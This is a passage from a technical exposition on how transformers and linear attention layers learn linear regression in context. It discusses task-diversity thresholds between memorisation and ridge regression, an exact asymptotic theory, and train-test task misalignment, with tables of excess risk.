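For a = 2, a layer trained on 400 examples and tested on 40 has about √10 ≈ 3.2 times the excess risk of ridge regression, up to constants, because it magnifies the low-variance directions too much for a short prompt.

### Training on a fixed set of tasks

In both analyses, every prompt has a new task. If the training set instead contained many prompts from a limited number of tasks, k, Theorem 20 would still apply, but only to new prompts from those same tasks.

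The best predictor for such training data is a memoriser. It compares the prompt with every weight vector w_j seen in training and predicts with the average Σ pⱼwⱼ, where pⱼ is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩)² / (2σ²)).

This is the Bayes predictor when all k tasks are equally likely. It does badly on new tasks because its estimate is always an average of the training tasks' weight vectors. If the training tasks come from a Gaussian distribution, the best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression.

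Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of the two a transformer learns. The main experiments used d = 8, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. The transformer had 8 layers, 2 heads per layer and a width of 128, and trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 tasks, it closely matched the memoriser. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memoriser on new tasks, but its training loss was higher than the memoriser's would have been.

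To locate the change, they increased the number of prompts while keeping the tasks fixed. We would expect more prompts per task to favour memorisation, and this happened with up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. With 2¹⁵ tasks or more, extra prompts brought the model closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. At the threshold, the model had seen each task in roughly 4,000 to 8,000 different prompts.

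Raventós and colleagues tested whether models above the threshold would memorise if trained for longer. They used a smaller model, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and quadrupling its training time left the threshold unchanged. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the model first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memoriser, after a number of steps that grew roughly as the square root of k. Above the threshold, it had not begun to move towards the memoriser after two million steps, far more than this pattern predicts it would need. It might still do so with even longer training, but the results make slow memorisation a less convincing explanation for the threshold.

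Lack of storage doesn't fully explain the threshold either. The layers of a standard GPT-2 network of this size have about 1.6 million weights, whereas 2¹⁵ tasks in 8 dimensions amount to 262,144 numbers. Capacity does matter in the small model, where greater width or depth raised the threshold, but greater width had no effect in the larger model.

The threshold grew only in proportion to the dimension when the signal-to-noise ratio stayed the same:

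| Dimension d | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (tasks) | about 2¹⁴ | about 2¹⁵ | about 2¹⁶ |

The memoriser needs far more training tasks as the dimension grows, because each new task has to be close to one of them. With 2²⁰ (about a million) random training vectors, approximating a new vector by the best multiple of the one closest in direction typically leaves a squared error of 3 per cent of the new vector's squared length in 8 dimensions and almost half in 32. With this many tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three dimensions tested.

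Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, consistently lowered the threshold, although the resulting models were less accurate. This is compatible with the small role of the norm in Theorem 20. The theorem bounds the gap between training and test loss on the same distribution of tasks, and this gap can be small for both the memoriser and ridge regression. Weight decay can still affect which of the two solutions the model learns.

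### An exact theory for one linear layer

The effects of n, k and N are easier to separate for a single linear attention layer. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) derives the layer's exact average error in a limit where N and k grow in proportion to d, and n grows in proportion to d². Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with d = 100 agree closely with the formulas.

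The layer's prediction is a linear function of about d² trainable numbers, so pretraining is itself a least-squares problem with n examples and d² unknowns. If every prompt has its own task, we can simplify their result for n > d² to

excess over the best layer = (σ² + e*) · d²/(n − d²),

where e* is the best layer's own excess risk. This has the same form as the error of ordinary least squares, with σ² + e* as the noise. In the running example with 400 examples, about 2,500 prompts leave the trained layer with twice the excess risk of the best layer, and about 21,400 bring it within 10 per cent.

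The predicted error becomes infinite at n = d². At that point the layer has just enough weights to fit every training label, including the noise, but those weights must be enormous. With fewer prompts, many solutions fit the training data, and the theory uses the one with the smallest norm, which has finite error. A ridge penalty on the layer's weights lowers the peak. Lu and colleagues also found such a peak in softmax transformers with up to three blocks, at a number of prompts proportional to d raised to a power between 1.7 and 2.1. They trained these models on the same prompts thousands of times, and don't expect the peak to carry over to models trained on each text only once, as large language models mostly are.

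The formulas also show how many distinct tasks the layer needs. With unlimited prompts, the k tasks affect the layer only through their average squared size in each direction. Let r be this average, scaled so that its mean over all directions is 1, and let q = (1 + σ²)d/N. The trained layer multiplies its estimate in that direction by r/(r + q). If k is smaller than d, then r is zero in at least d − k directions, and the layer ignores them. In the running example, this gives the following excess risks:

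| Distinct tasks | New tasks, N = 40 | Training tasks, N = 40 | New tasks, N = 400 | Training tasks, N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.068 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Unlimited | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

With 10 pretraining tasks, the layer does much better on those tasks than on new ones, but with 200 the difference almost disappears. As prompts become very long, this change becomes a sharp transition at k = d, where k is the number of pretraining tasks. When k < d, the excess risk is at least 1 − k/d higher on new tasks than on training tasks, and when k > d the gap is zero.

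Both this transition and the threshold of Raventós and colleagues grow in proportion to d, but theirs is at about 2,000 tasks per dimension rather than one. The two thresholds measure different things, because the linear layer cannot store individual tasks. It retains only their average size in each direction, which takes about d tasks to estimate. A deep transformer can recognise individual tasks, particularly after training on thousands of prompts from each. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with a two-block softmax transformer, the gap in performance between new and training tasks almost closed at k slightly below d. That experiment used 10d² prompts, or only about 10d per task near the transition.

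Large weights can also make this model worse on new tasks as prompts get longer. Suppose it is trained on 4,400 prompts from 10 tasks in 20 dimensions. In the ten directions that no training task uses, the layer receives only sampling error, which shrinks as prompts get longer. A fit without a penalty therefore uses ever larger weights there to match the noise in the training labels. A new task has a full-sized signal in those directions, which the large weights magnify. By Lu and colleagues' formula, lengthening all prompts from 400 to 4,000 examples raises the excess risk on new tasks from 0.78 to about 2.6. They note that this growth occurs only without a ridge penalty.

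### Training tasks unlike the test tasks

New tasks may also come from a different distribution than the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact theory to task weights with any covariance in training and any other at test time. The inputs still have identity covariance.

With unlimited prompts and tasks, their result has a simple form. Let c be the variance of the training tasks in some direction and t that of the test tasks, both scaled to an average of 1. The layer multiplies its estimate in that direction by c/(c + q), so a fraction q/(c + q) of the signal is missing. The error from misalignment is the average over directions of

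t · (q/(c + q))².

Sampling error adds q times the average of (c/(c + q))². With finitely many prompts and tasks, the layer learns the variances c only approximately, so the general formula replaces (q/(c + q))² with a more complicated function.

In the running example with 40 examples, suppose the training tasks have variance 1.9 in ten directions and 0.1 in the other ten. The excess risk is then 0.28 on tasks from the same distribution, 0.24 on tasks that use only the strong directions, and 0.93 on tasks that use only the weak ones. The layer therefore does better on the strong directions alone than on the distribution it was trained on. Letey and colleagues prove that, for n > d² and a fixed total variance, the easiest test tasks lie entirely along the strongest training direction.

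More training tasks can also make the layer worse on poorly aligned test tasks. If a test task lies in a direction where the training tasks have almost no variance, a layer that has learned the training distribution misses nearly all of the signal. Its estimates in the other directions add sampling error, so it does worse than an untrained layer that predicts zero.

When there are few training tasks, drawing them from a different distribution than the test tasks can lower the test error. Letey and colleagues found this for tasks whose variance falls off as a power of the direction's rank. When the number of training tasks k was small, the error was lower if the training tasks had a steeper fall-off than the test tasks. Concentrating a limited number of tasks on the most important directions lets the layer learn those well instead of learning all directions poorly. Too steep a fall-off makes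 the layer worse, and the advantage shrinks as k grows. With unlimited tasks and prompts, matching the test distribution is best by definition, because training then minimises the test error directly.

They also trained a two-layer softmax transformer with MLPs in 20 dimensions and tested it on many task distributions. The misalignment term from the linear theory ranked these distributions by error almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A much simpler measure, the trace of the product of the test covariance and the inverse training covariance, reached 0.96, so the result is stronger evidence that alignment matters than that the exact formula is right. The theory and the experiment vary only the distribution of w*, not the input covariance, where a mismatch can increase error much more.
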